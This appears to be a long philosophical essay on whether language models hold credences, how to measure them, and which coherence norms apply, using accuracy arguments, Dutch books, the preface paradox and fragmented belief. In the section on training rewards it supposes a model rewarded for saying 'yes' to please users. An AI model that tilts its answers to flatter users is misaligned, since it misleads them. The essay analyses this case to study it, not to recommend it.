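cr(p) = P("yes" | "Is it the case that p?")

This number is too low, because a model can also agree by answering "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". Hofweber and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all assenting answers, including those several tokens long, and call the sum as(p). They don't tell the model to answer only yes or no, because that instruction changes the text the model is continuing, and they want a method that applies to every model as it stands.

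The sum is still too low, because a model can also avoid the question, for example by replying that an AI system cannot discuss such matters. A model that was certain of p but dodged half of all such questions would get a credence of at most 0.5. Hofweber and colleagues therefore also add up the probabilities of all dissenting answers, call this sum ds(p), and leave everything else out:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

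For practical purposes they suggest counting only "yes" and "no", though how close this comes to the full ratio has to be checked for each model.

Let p again be the claim that Crimea is a territory of Russia. Suppose that when asked whether p, a model gives a total probability of 0.42 to assenting answers and 0.18 to dissenting ones. Its credence in p is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7. When asked whether not-p, it gives 0.30 to assent and 0.20 to dissent, so its credence in not-p is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The two credences sum to 1.3, which violates probabilism because it requires them to sum to 1.

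The definition allows this, and Hofweber and colleagues think it should. If the definition guaranteed coherence, no model could be incoherent. They hold that a rational model would assent to not-p exactly as strongly as it dissents from p, but that this is at best a norm for credences and not part of what a credence is. In the example, the two numbers are 0.30 and 0.18. This norm isn't quite right, because dissent from not-p matters too. A model that gave 0.09 to assent to not-p and 0.21 to dissent from it would have a credence of 0.3 in not-p, which is coherent with 0.7 in p, although 0.09 is not 0.18. Probabilism requires only that the ratio of assent to dissent for not-p be the inverse of the ratio for p, here 3:7 and 7:3.

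Pretrained models also have this ratio, and it should roughly match the share of writers who would say yes. But if Hofweber and colleagues are right that these models have no beliefs, the ratio does not measure the strength of a belief.

### Hedges, wording and insincerity

Keeling and Street derive the same ratio in almost the same way, but reject it because it leaves out relevant words. When a model is asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it gives some probability to irrelevant words such as "triangle" and "Basingstoke", and it seems right to leave these out. But the ratio also leaves out "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the question.

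Hofweber and colleagues deliberately ignore hedges when determining a model's credence. They regard it as a further coherence norm that a model should say it is certain only if its credence is high. If hedges helped determine the credence, nobody could use the credence to check whether the hedges were appropriate. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first half as assent.

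That reading works for "I am quite sure that p" but not for "I doubt it", which contains no assent to split off. Suppose a model answers "I doubt it" with probability 0.96, "yes" with probability 0.03 and "no" with probability 0.01. Its credence comes out as 0.75, although it almost always expresses doubt. If a model nearly always declines to answer, the ratio also depends entirely on the few answers it does give.

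Putting the hedges back in is also hard. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, for example, a probability of 70% for "yes" with one of 12% for "probably". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers a practical method, a prompt that asks for a score from 0 to 100 for how confident a sentence's tone is. If "probably" scored 60 and the remaining 18% went to "no", the average would be 0.77, compared with 0.80 if one leaves out the "probably" answers. But this method would assign a credence of 0.6 both to a model that always says "probably" and to one that says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. The first model seems unsure, while the second may be switching between two confident opinions.

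Keeling and Street's other objection is that the probabilities change with the wording of the question. A model can respond differently to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", though both ask about the same proposition. Translation can increase the difference. GPT-4's ratio for Crimea would presumably have been high in Russian and low in Ukrainian, and it is hard to see why either language should determine what the model believes.

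One could average a model's probabilities for p over many wordings. Keeling and Street consider a similar idea, but they want an independent reason to think that the result would track the model's credence. One could also count the variation as a fault in the model, as Hofweber and colleagues do when its answers about p and not-p don't match. But a model with a credence of 0.7 in p under one wording and 0.3 under another has no single credence in p, so it is unclear which number must sum to 1 with its credence in not-p.

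Finally, a model's statements might not reflect its beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues restrict their account to what they call revealed belief, and they accept that it fails for a model that can lie. Role-play creates the same problem even without an intention to deceive. If a model is playing Darwin, the Minimal Assent Connection measures the character's credences, which may differ from the network's own.

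### Other ways to read a credence

Machine-learning researchers measure a model's credence in several ways, often side by side. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, measures a model's "belief" by the probabilities of its tokens, by the stability of its answers when someone repeats the question, and by the confidence it states when asked. Keeling and Street have doubts about all three measures. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so a model that says "75%" might just as well have said "90%".

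Asking many times and counting the answers reduces this problem, but the count depends on settings that the user controls. The most important is the temperature, T. The program divides the model's score for each token by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates differences. A model that gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at T = 1 will say "yes" about 84% of the time at T = 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling at T = 1 without excluding unlikely tokens is the least arbitrary choice, because training usually uses T = 1. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the proportions a reliable sign of credence.

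The readouts can differ widely for the same model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compared three of them on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They had it answer 1,500 factual questions sixteen times each. They asked it to state the probability that its answer was correct, measured the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" when it checked the answer, and counted how many of the sixteen answers had the same meaning.

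The stated numbers and the true/false probabilities were almost always close to an extreme, while the proportions of matching answers covered the whole range. The proportions also separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better, with the correct answer scoring higher about 83% of the time, compared with 56% for stated numbers and 60% for true/false probabilities. Guessing would achieve 50%.

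Which readout makes the model look coherent depends on the test. Credences in rival answers to one question should sum to 1, and the proportions do so automatically. Under the other two readouts, the model often gave several different answers and was nearly certain of each, so the sum exceeded 1 by about five for stated numbers and about four for true/false probabilities. The proportions did worse on two-step questions, where a model should not be more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step when it is given the first. The proportions violated this rule on 31% of questions, compared with 4.9% for a readout that stayed near certainty, which left little room for violations.

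Matta and colleagues explain that such a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the readout misreports them, or both. To tell these apart, they propose rewording the questions. If the readout gives the same number under every wording and the violations remain, the beliefs are incoherent. Yet they attribute the 31% to the model itself, even though their readout failed this test: the proportions shifted by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of the same question. With only sixteen answers per question, chance alone would also produce some shifts and violations. Matta and colleagues also sampled at T = 0.5, which Keeling and Street would count as a distortion.

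None of this shows that models lack credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have them, but call the evidence inconclusive. Even when probes succeed, they might be detecting some state other than belief, and that state need not come in degrees.

One reply is that people's credences are no easier to measure. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, recounts a talk about medical decisions by language models. Someone in the audience objected to the word "beliefs", and the speaker answered that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a perfect measure of credence before ascribing any. It helps less with Qwen, because anyone asking whether that model is coherent still has to choose between three readouts that yield different results.

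### The accuracy argument

Suppose that some readout is good enough, and that it gives a model a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. To explain what is wrong with this, Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument from accuracy. If truth is the standard for belief, a credence should be as close as possible to 1 when the proposition is true and to 0 when it is false. The Brier penalty measures how far credences fall short by squaring each error and adding up the squares:

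penalty = (truth value of p₁ − cr(p₁))² + … + (truth value of pₙ − cr(pₙ))²

If p is true, the model's errors are 0.3 and 0.6, and its penalty is 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. If p is false, the errors are 0.7 and 0.4, and the penalty is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. Now compare a model with credences of 0.55 and 0.45:

| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
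| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second model does better whether or not p is true, so we can tell that the first model's credences are worse without knowing anything about Crimea.

The same repair works for any incoherent pair. Credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p sum to 1.3, so we subtract half of the 0.3 excess from each. This makes the two errors equal without changing their total. If p is true, the errors go from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.45 each, and if p is false, they go from 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.55 each. For a given total, the sum of the squared errors is smallest when the errors are equal, so the penalty falls in both cases. If the credences sum to less than 1, we add half of the shortfall to each instead.

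A coherent pair cannot be beaten in this way. Its two errors are already equal, so another pair can have a lower penalty only if its total error is lower. But the total error if p is true and the total error if p is false always sum to 2, so lowering one raises the other.

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce proved a general version. As Hofweber and colleagues state it, for any credence function that violates the axioms of probability, there is another that satisfies them and has a lower Brier penalty however the world turns out. This is not always true of credence functions that satisfy the axioms. Probabilism follows if one also assumes that credences aim only at accuracy, that the Brier penalty measures accuracy properly, and that it is irrational to have credences when others would certainly be more accurate.

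The argument against incoherence depends heavily on the second of these assumptions. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding the errors without squaring them. Then credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p have a total error of 0.9 if p is true and 1.1 if it is false, and credences of 0.55 and 0.45 have the same totals. Since the two totals always sum to 2, no pair of credences can have a lower total than another in both cases, and the argument fails. A defender of the Brier penalty can reply that unsquared errors are a bad measure of credence because they reward exaggeration. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim would expect the smallest error from a credence of 1, whereas under the Brier penalty she would expect to do best with 0.6.

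The argument also fails to take evidence into account. The coherent pairs that beat 0.7 and 0.6 whether or not p is true all put the credence in p between about 0.53 and 0.57. But if the evidence clearly supports a credence of 0.7, the model should keep it and lower its credence in not-p to 0.3. This pair is coherent, but if p is false its penalty is 0.98, up from 0.65 for the original pair. The argument can therefore show that something is wrong with a set of credences without showing how to correct it. Coherent credences also aren't always more accurate, since a coherent model that was 99% sure of a falsehood would do far worse than either model in the table.

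### What training rewards

Hofweber and colleagues think the accuracy argument applies to models trained for truthfulness as well as to people. But rewarding a model for correct answers differs from giving it a lower Brier penalty. Suppose a model answers yes or no at random in proportion to its credence and gets one point for each correct answer. Its chance of a wrong answer is then its unsquared error, so this reward doesn't favor credences of 0.55 and 0.45 in a claim and its negation over credences of 0.7 and 0.6.

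Rewarding correct answers can even favour incoherence. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein describes a model that gives probability 0.4 to each of two incompatible claims, A and B, and so 0.8 to "A or B". If it always gives the likelier answer, it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B". Whichever claims are true, exactly two of these answers are correct. If the model's probabilities are right, every consistent set of answers gets fewer correct on average (denying all three, for example, gets 1.4). Training that rewarded the inconsistent answers would push the model's probabilities of saying yes to A, B and "A or B" towards 0, 0 and 1. Those credences are incoherent because the third should be the sum of the first two.

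Training for accuracy may therefore not make a model's credences subject to the accuracy argument. This depends on how the developers score the answers. If they ask the model for a probability and score its answer with the Brier penalty, the argument applies to the probabilities it states, though not automatically to the probability it assigns to answering "yes".

Developers also reward many things besides accuracy. Suppose that users like to hear "yes", and that the model's reward includes a bonus of 0.2 times its credence in whatever they ask about. The incoherent model gets a bonus of 0.26, which lowers its penalty to 0.19 if p is true and 0.39 if p is false. The coherent model gets a bonus of only 0.20, so its penalties are 0.205 and 0.405. The incoherent model now does better in both cases, and no coherent pair of credences beats it in both.

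Hofweber and colleagues could reply that accuracy is still the standard for the model's beliefs, whatever else its developers reward. This is a good reply if the model has internal states that track the truth separately from its users' wishes, because the accuracy argument then applies to those states. But the Minimal Assent Connection measures the model's answers rather than those states, and post-training shapes the answers with every reward at once. A model that says yes too often to please its users might therefore have perfectly coherent beliefs but an incoherent ratio.

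### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues that no amount of training can make a language model fully coherent, because of how it chooses its words. He assumes that an ideal model's token probabilities are coherent, so that its answers about A, B and "A or B" reflect a single view. He argues that such a model will still give incoherent answers, as in the example of the two incompatible claims.

Some philosophers don't think inconsistent guesses are irrational. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) say in *Assertion is Weak* that it is natural to say "I think Claire will win" in a lottery where Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets and 1,500 other people hold one each, even though her chance is only 1/4. Goldstein therefore moves from assertions to bets and choices, where incoherence costs money.

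In his first case, a model has to name a fair price for bets that pay $100. Suppose it is undecided between three hypotheses about how likely A and B are, and again A and B cannot both be true:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it will price A at $30 and B at $40, as the first hypothesis implies. It will price "A or B" at $30, because the second and third hypotheses both imply that price and have a combined probability of 0.6. A bookmaker can then sell the model the bets on A and B for $70 and buy a bet on "A or B" from it for $30. If A or B happens, the model wins $100 and owes $100. If neither happens, no bet pays out. The model loses $40 either way, so these bets form a Dutch book. A person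 with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and get coherent probabilities of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

In the second case, the model chooses between actions. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to its preference order being A, B, C, and 0.2 to each of the orders B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. For each pair, the likelier answer has a probability of 0.6, so the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. This is the same circle that majority voting produced from three consistent authors. An agent with these preferences that started with B would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with B again and less money. Goldstein takes this "money pump" to show that the model's preferences cannot be those of an ideal agent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) makes the same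 point formally: no assignment of utilities can represent choices that run in a circle.

Both cases depend on how the model divides its probability. If one order of preference has a probability above one half, the more likely answer always follows that order, so no circle can arise. Chatbots usually pick their answers at random in proportion to the probabilities, and Goldstein notes that circles are then possible whenever two orders have any probability. But they may be rare. In his example, where each choice has a probability of 0.6, three separate answers form a circle 28% of the time, but they would do so only about 5% of the time if a model gave 95% to one order and 5% to its reverse.

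Goldstein also assumes that a model will remain uncertain about what to say, because its training text is varied and training discourages extreme predictions. This is reasonable for a pretrained model, but post-training, which he sets aside as irrelevant, can change how uncertain the model is about what to say. Suppose developers reward a model for forecasts with a low Brier penalty. For a model with the three hypotheses in the table, answering 21% gives the lowest expected penalty for A, so training would push it to give that answer nearly every time. It would then be almost certain what to say but still unsure whether A will happen. Goldstein considers token probabilities of this kind and objects that they would predict the training text badly, but developers who reward good forecasts don't need the model to predict that text.

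Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can list the three hypotheses, calculate the average and then state it. It still produces one likely token after another, but in doing so it performs the calculation that Goldstein says next-word prediction cannot replace. There is some evidence that this helps. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility theory in language models, but substantially fewer when the models used additional reasoning tokens. The same paper reports that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that incoherent models can be directly exploited through Dutch books and money pumps.

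Current models can therefore be exploited, as Goldstein predicts, but their improvement with reasoning counts against his claim that their architecture makes this inevitable. Violating the axioms also doesn't by itself lose a model money. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that exploitation doesn't appear in the theorem behind expected utility theory, and that separate money-pump arguments are needed to connect the two.

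Goldstein accepts that a model could avoid incoherence within a single conversation. His cases put each question in a new conversation, but a capable model that had already priced A at $30 and B at $40 in the same conversation could use those prices to set "A or B" at $70. He suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, but a system with a record of its earlier trades could refuse the trade that would complete the cycle. On his view, the coherent agent would then be specific to the conversation, and the underlying model would still be incoherent.

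Goldstein also denies that the probabilities behind the Minimal Assent Connection play the role of beliefs, partly because of these cases. Beliefs should lead to largely coherent actions, and the model's bets and choices are not coherent. He adds that a person's beliefs lead to action together with her desires. If she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, she takes an umbrella. A model's probability of saying "yes" leads to that answer without any desire. Hofweber and colleagues themselves say that beliefs and desires explain intelligent behaviour, so they cannot easily dismiss this point. But Goldstein doesn't consider it decisive, because a network could in principle develop beliefs and desires deep inside that together control its token probabilities.

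A model that reasons in writing may come closer to the human pattern. It might estimate that rain is 70% likely, note that the user wants to stay dry, and recommend an umbrella for that reason. If anything here is a credence, the best candidate is the 70% the model used in its reasoning. That number might differ from the one we would get by asking the model in a new conversation whether it will rain and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no".

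## How much coherence to ask for

No human has fully coherent beliefs, so even if coherence norms apply to language models, it would be odd to demand perfect coherence from them. Some inconsistencies are hardly faults, and others would not be worth removing.

### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who seems to have good reasons for being inconsistent. Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 100 claims. She has checked each one carefully and believes it. But she knows that careful historians make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book must contain at least one error. Her 101 beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems more reasonable than an author who thinks his book is flawless.

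Suppose that she has a credence of 0.99 in each claim, and that the claims are independent, so that learning whether one is true would tell her nothing about the others. Her credence that all of them are true should then be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

She should therefore be about 63% sure that the book contains a mistake, and her credences are coherent. A problem arises only if her beliefs must also be consistent. To bring the chance of a mistake down to 50% or less, she would have to delete 32 claims, each of them 99% likely to be true.

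Some philosophers conclude that a thinker's beliefs don't always have to be consistent. Others hold that full belief requires more than high credence, and that the historian believes only that each claim is very likely. This view keeps the consistency norm but implies that people have few beliefs, because almost everything they think is open to a little doubt.

Probabilism gives a more exact limit. If n claims cannot all be true, at least one is false, so a coherent thinker's doubts about them must add up to at least 1:

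(1 − cr(p₁)) + … + (1 − cr(pₙ)) ≥ 1

A coherent thinker cannot be more than 50% sure of both of two contradictory claims. If three claims conflict only as a set, like those about the cities, she cannot be more than two-thirds sure of every one. With 101 such claims, she can be 99% sure of every one. An inconsistency can therefore be harmless if it is spread over a hundred beliefs, but not if it is a contradiction between two confident ones.

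A chatbot that answers thousands of factual questions and also warns that it makes mistakes is in the historian's position, and nobody should fault it for that. That defence doesn't cover GPT-4's two answers about Crimea if both express a single thinker's confident beliefs.

The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. If all 100 claims came from one archive and were either all true or all false, the chance that they were all true could be as high as 0.99. Many of a model's errors may also share a source, so we can't work out how confident it should be in all its claims together from its confidence in each one alone.

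### Limited time and memory

The historian could not remove her inconsistency without losing something valuable. Other inconsistencies are worth removing, but the person who holds them can't find them or can't tell what to change. Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), argued that a person who discovers a conflict among her beliefs may lack the time or knowledge to resolve it. It can then be reasonable for her to keep the conflicting beliefs for now, if she avoids inferences that exploit the conflict.

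The proviso matters because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. From p, one can infer "p or pigs can fly", which together with not-p implies that pigs can fly. A person who reasoned this way from a single unresolved conflict could end up believing anything. Harman also rejected unlimited closure because it would clutter the mind.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak estimated how long a full check for consistency would take. The simplest method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic sentences, so each added sentence doubles the number of rows. Even a computer that checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, and had been running since the beginning of the universe, could not have finished the table for 138 independent sentences. Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to make some of the appropriate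 inferences from its beliefs, but need not make all of them.

Modern programs avoid going through every row and often handle much larger sets, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking only pairs of claims takes less computation, though 1,000 claims form 499,500 pairs. It would also miss conflicts that appear only when three claims are taken together, and the same 1,000 claims form more than 166 million sets of three.

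Probabilism is even more demanding. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Julia Staffel's work on degrees of rationality, points out that a coherent thinker has credence 1 in every logical truth, yet most people would understandably give an unproven mathematical theorem a credence of 0.5. It seems harsh to call them irrational for not having found the proof.

Language models also have limits, but they differ from people's. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and it can do more by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers can also run millions of checks, which no person would have the patience to do. Limited resources therefore excuse incoherence less in a model than in a person, though they always excuse some of it.

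Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, warn against pursuing "coherence at all cost". Ideally, editing one of a model's beliefs would also change every belief that depends on it. But a person who sees something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then gets on with her life, without working out everything that follows. Hase and colleagues consider this rational, and they expect models that act in the world to face the same choice between making their beliefs more coherent and pursuing their other goals. They also knew of no study comparing editing methods that gave each method the same amount of computation, so a method could look better just because it used more.

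Limited resources do not excuse every failure of coherence. For example, they do not excuse a model that affirms both "Crimea is a territory of Russia" and its denial in one paragraph, because recognizing the contradiction takes almost no effort when the two claims appear together.

### Degrees of incoherence

If full coherence is out of reach, a norm that only separates coherent thinkers from incoherent ones puts nearly everyone in the same class. Lyle Zynda compared the ideal of coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but parts closer to the specification work better, so it can still be used to rank them. Staffel (2018) similarly argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

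This requires a way to measure incoherence. De Bona and Staffel propose, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022), that it is the distance from a thinker's credences to the nearest coherent ones. If we measure inaccuracy by the Brier penalty, the distance is the sum of the squared differences. For credences of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so the incoherence is

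(0.7 − 0.55)² + (0.6 − 0.45)² = 0.045

Moving to the nearest coherent pair would also lower the Brier penalty by exactly 0.045, whether p is true or false. On this measure, a thinker's incoherence always equals the largest improvement in accuracy she could guarantee by changing her credences.

De Bona and Staffel also show that a thinker doesn't have to go all the way to benefit. Every step along the straight line to the nearest coherent credences makes her more accurate, however the world turns out. The second row of the table is halfway along that line:

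| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Incoherence | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.011 | 0.416 | 0.616 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.450 | 0.050 |

Going halfway brings three-quarters of the improvement. But becoming less incoherent in some other way doesn't guarantee any improvement. In the last row, credences of 0.1 and 0.8 are much closer to coherence than the original pair, yet far less accurate if p is true.

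The guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving towards them is certain to lower his Brier penalty. But because he knows the chances, he should keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. If the coin landed heads, this change would raise his penalty from 0.68 to 1.28, but his expected penalty would be 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the nearest coherent credences.

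Konek shows that repairing incoherence in the wrong way can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose Joshua can choose between a bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. His credence of 0.2 in heads leads him to choose the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he raises his credence towards 0.5, he will switch to the first bet once it passes one-third, and that bet is worth only 3.8. The same change makes him harder to exploit with a Dutch book, so being hard to exploit is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. Konek also remarks that conspiracy theorists may be just as coherent as expert forecasters.

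This doesn't refute Staffel, who says that her theory evaluates credences and is not general advice on how to change them. Konek keeps her strategy and replaces only her measure of practical value. But the case matters for repairing language models, because a program that moved a model's credences to the nearest coherent ones without looking at the evidence would sometimes worsen the credence that was right.

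*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) objects to ranking thinkers by their incoherence at all, because learning something new can make an incoherent thinker more incoherent, depending on what she happens to learn. To see how, suppose that someone divides her credence over p and a piece of evidence e as follows:

| | e | not-e |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| not-p | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Credence in the column as a whole | 0.5 | 0.5 |

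The credences in the first column add up correctly, but those in the second add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Her credences in p and not-p are 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 1.1. If she learns e and conditionalizes, they become 0.6 and 0.4, which is coherent. If she learns not-e, both become 0.6 and the total rises to 1.2. Whether she becomes more or less coherent depends on which of the two she happens to learn.

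One could reply that conditionalization was designed for coherent thinkers, and that incoherent thinkers should use a rule that never makes them more incoherent. The objection still counts against ranking two models by a single measurement, because their ranking might change after both read the same document.

It is still useful to know how large an incoherence is. Someone with credences of 0.61 in p and 0.4 in not-p has an incoherence of 0.00005. A model that was certain of both p and not-p would have an incoherence of 0.5, ten thousand times as large. The two should not get the same verdict, and a developer with limited time should start with the second.

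### Fragmented belief

A measure of this kind assumes that the thinker has a single set of credences. David Lewis doubted that people always do. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true, but not all three. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, so he never used all three together. He corrected the conflict when he noticed it.

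Robert Stalnaker used a similar idea in *Inquiry* (1984) to explain why people fail to draw conclusions. A person can be in several belief states at once, each consistent and each guiding her actions in a different kind of situation. She may know every premise of an argument without believing the conclusion, because the premises belong to different states and she must combine them to see what follows.

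Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that fragmentation can even be useful. If people tend to believe what they see or hear before checking it, some of their beliefs will be false. A false belief would immediately affect everything connected with it in a perfectly unified mind, but in a fragmented mind the error stays within one fragment, and the others may help the person discover it.

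GPT-4's answers about Crimea look a little like Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, with the language of the question determining which fragment is active. If this description is right, GPT-4 did have inconsistent beliefs, because fragments, unlike personas, all belong to the same thinker. On Worsnip's account, keeping beliefs in separate compartments can allow a person to remain incoherent, so fragmentation would explain the inconsistency without making it acceptable.

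But a fragment has to account for more than one answer. If GPT-4, when writing in Russian, also treated Crimea as Russian in questions about visas, postcodes and maps, it would make sense to attribute a fragment to it. If its answer changed with every small change in wording, we would have to assume a new fragment for each wording. Those fragments would explain nothing, and the norm of consistency would rule out no contradiction, because anyone could assign the two conflicting claims to different fragments.

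When Lewis noticed the conflict, he gave up two of his three beliefs for good and kept only the belief that the street and the railway were roughly parallel. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but its weights stay the same, so the next user may meet the same conflict. Unless developers retrain the model or give it some lasting memory, its fragments never merge. The advantage Egan describes also applies only partly to models. A model that kept a propaganda outlet's claims out of most conversations would protect most of its users, but those whose questions activated that fragment would get the false claims every time.

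We can reasonably ask a fragmented thinker to keep each fragment of her beliefs consistent and to combine fragments when a question depends on more than one. This demand is weaker than consistency across all her beliefs but stronger than consistency within a single conversation. For example, a model that translates a Russian report on Crimea for a Ukrainian reader, and then has to say what is true, cannot rely on only one fragment.

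### Ethics and politics

The subject, as well as the thinker, may limit how much coherence to ask for. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) distinguishes truths that are merely consistent from truths that are also linked, so that one can infer some from others. In geography, for example, a model that has learned that Yalta is in Crimea and that Crimea is on the Black Sea can reject a page that puts Yalta in Finland. If all truth is like this, a model can use what it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its corpus.

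Queloz argues that philosophers have given good reasons to doubt that truth is systematic in ethics and politics. Values such as liberty and equality may conflict, and knowing what one requires may be little help in working out what the other requires or how to weigh them. To the extent that this is right, a model has less basis for correcting its corpus, and people have less reason to leave moral decisions to it.

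Truths that don't form a system can still be consistent. Suppose that a woman ought to visit her father in hospital tonight, that she ought to look after a neighbour's child tonight because she promised to, and that she can't do both. These three claims lead to a contradiction only with the help of two further principles:

- If someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
- If someone ought to do something, she can do it.

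The first principle implies that the woman ought to do both things, and the second then implies that she can, but we have supposed that she can't. Bernard Williams rejected the first principle in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). A model that affirms all three claims about the woman therefore contradicts itself only if it also accepts both principles. A consistency test that assumed both principles would penalise the model for sharing Williams's view, and training on that test would teach it to deny that people have conflicting obligations.

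This doesn't permit a model to affirm and deny the same moral claim. If the claim that a rich country ought to open its borders can be true, it and its denial can't both be true. A chatbot that tells every user that people disagree about open borders, and sets out the main arguments, is consistent because it makes the same claim about the disagreement each time. But a chatbot that tells supporters that open borders are just and tells opponents that they are unjust contradicts itself. The two chatbots may produce many of the same sentences, so testers have to ask for the model's own verdict and accept "I take no position" as an answer.

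Reporting a disagreement isn't always the right response, since it can make a settled question look open. It would have worked for Crimea, though. GPT-4 could have answered in both languages that Russia controls the peninsula and that most states regard it as part of Ukraine, but the test required it to choose a single country.

How systematic a model should be also depends on why people want it to be systematic. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, Queloz (2025) identifies five reasons people have had for making their thought systematic. He argues that we should ask how far each applies to AI, and that these reasons determine how systematic a model needs to be, and when. He also criticizes explanations that appeal to too many principles, which he calls the "If you don't like my principles, I have others" problem. This would be a serious fault in a model that helps decide who receives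 a benefit, because the applicants have a claim to be judged by the same rules. It would matter much less in a model that suggests motives for characters in a novel.

### Consistency as a training signal

Developers may want coherent outputs whether or not a model has beliefs. Hase and colleagues note that if models are more like databases than agents, their inconsistencies are the fault of the people who built them. Consistency is also easy to test because nobody has to know the right answers, which has made it attractive for training models on questions that people cannot answer.

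The danger is that a coherent falsehood passes every consistency test. Krestnikov's false rules for mathematics were coherent, and Betz and Richardson's models became more consistent when they trained on their own texts, although their world contained no facts for them to get right. A model can even pass some tests without giving any information. If it answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, its credences in a claim and in that claim's denial sum to 1.

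Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) ran into both problems in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find out what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trained a probe to assign a probability to each version from the model's internal activity. The training minimised the following penalty:

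(P(yes version) − (1 − P(no version)))² + min(P(yes version), P(no version))²

The first part tests consistency, since it is zero only if the two probabilities sum to 1. The second part rules out the uninformative answer of 50% for both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

However, the penalty doesn't measure truth, so a probe that gave probability 1 to every falsehood and 0 to every truth would also get a perfect score. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score by detecting any property that divides questions into two groups. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the probes often detected which word they had added instead of which answer was true. The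 consistency test had narrowed the search, but it could not distinguish truth from other equally consistent properties.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) used a richer test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had a model search for labels for its own training examples, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for solutions to mathematics problems. The best set let the model predict each label from all the others and had no logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked correct. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on the true ones for checking mathematics and for questions about common misconceptions. But the method can only bring out distinctions the model already draws, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. For the same reason, it offers little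 protection against a falsehood that fits with everything else the model has learned.

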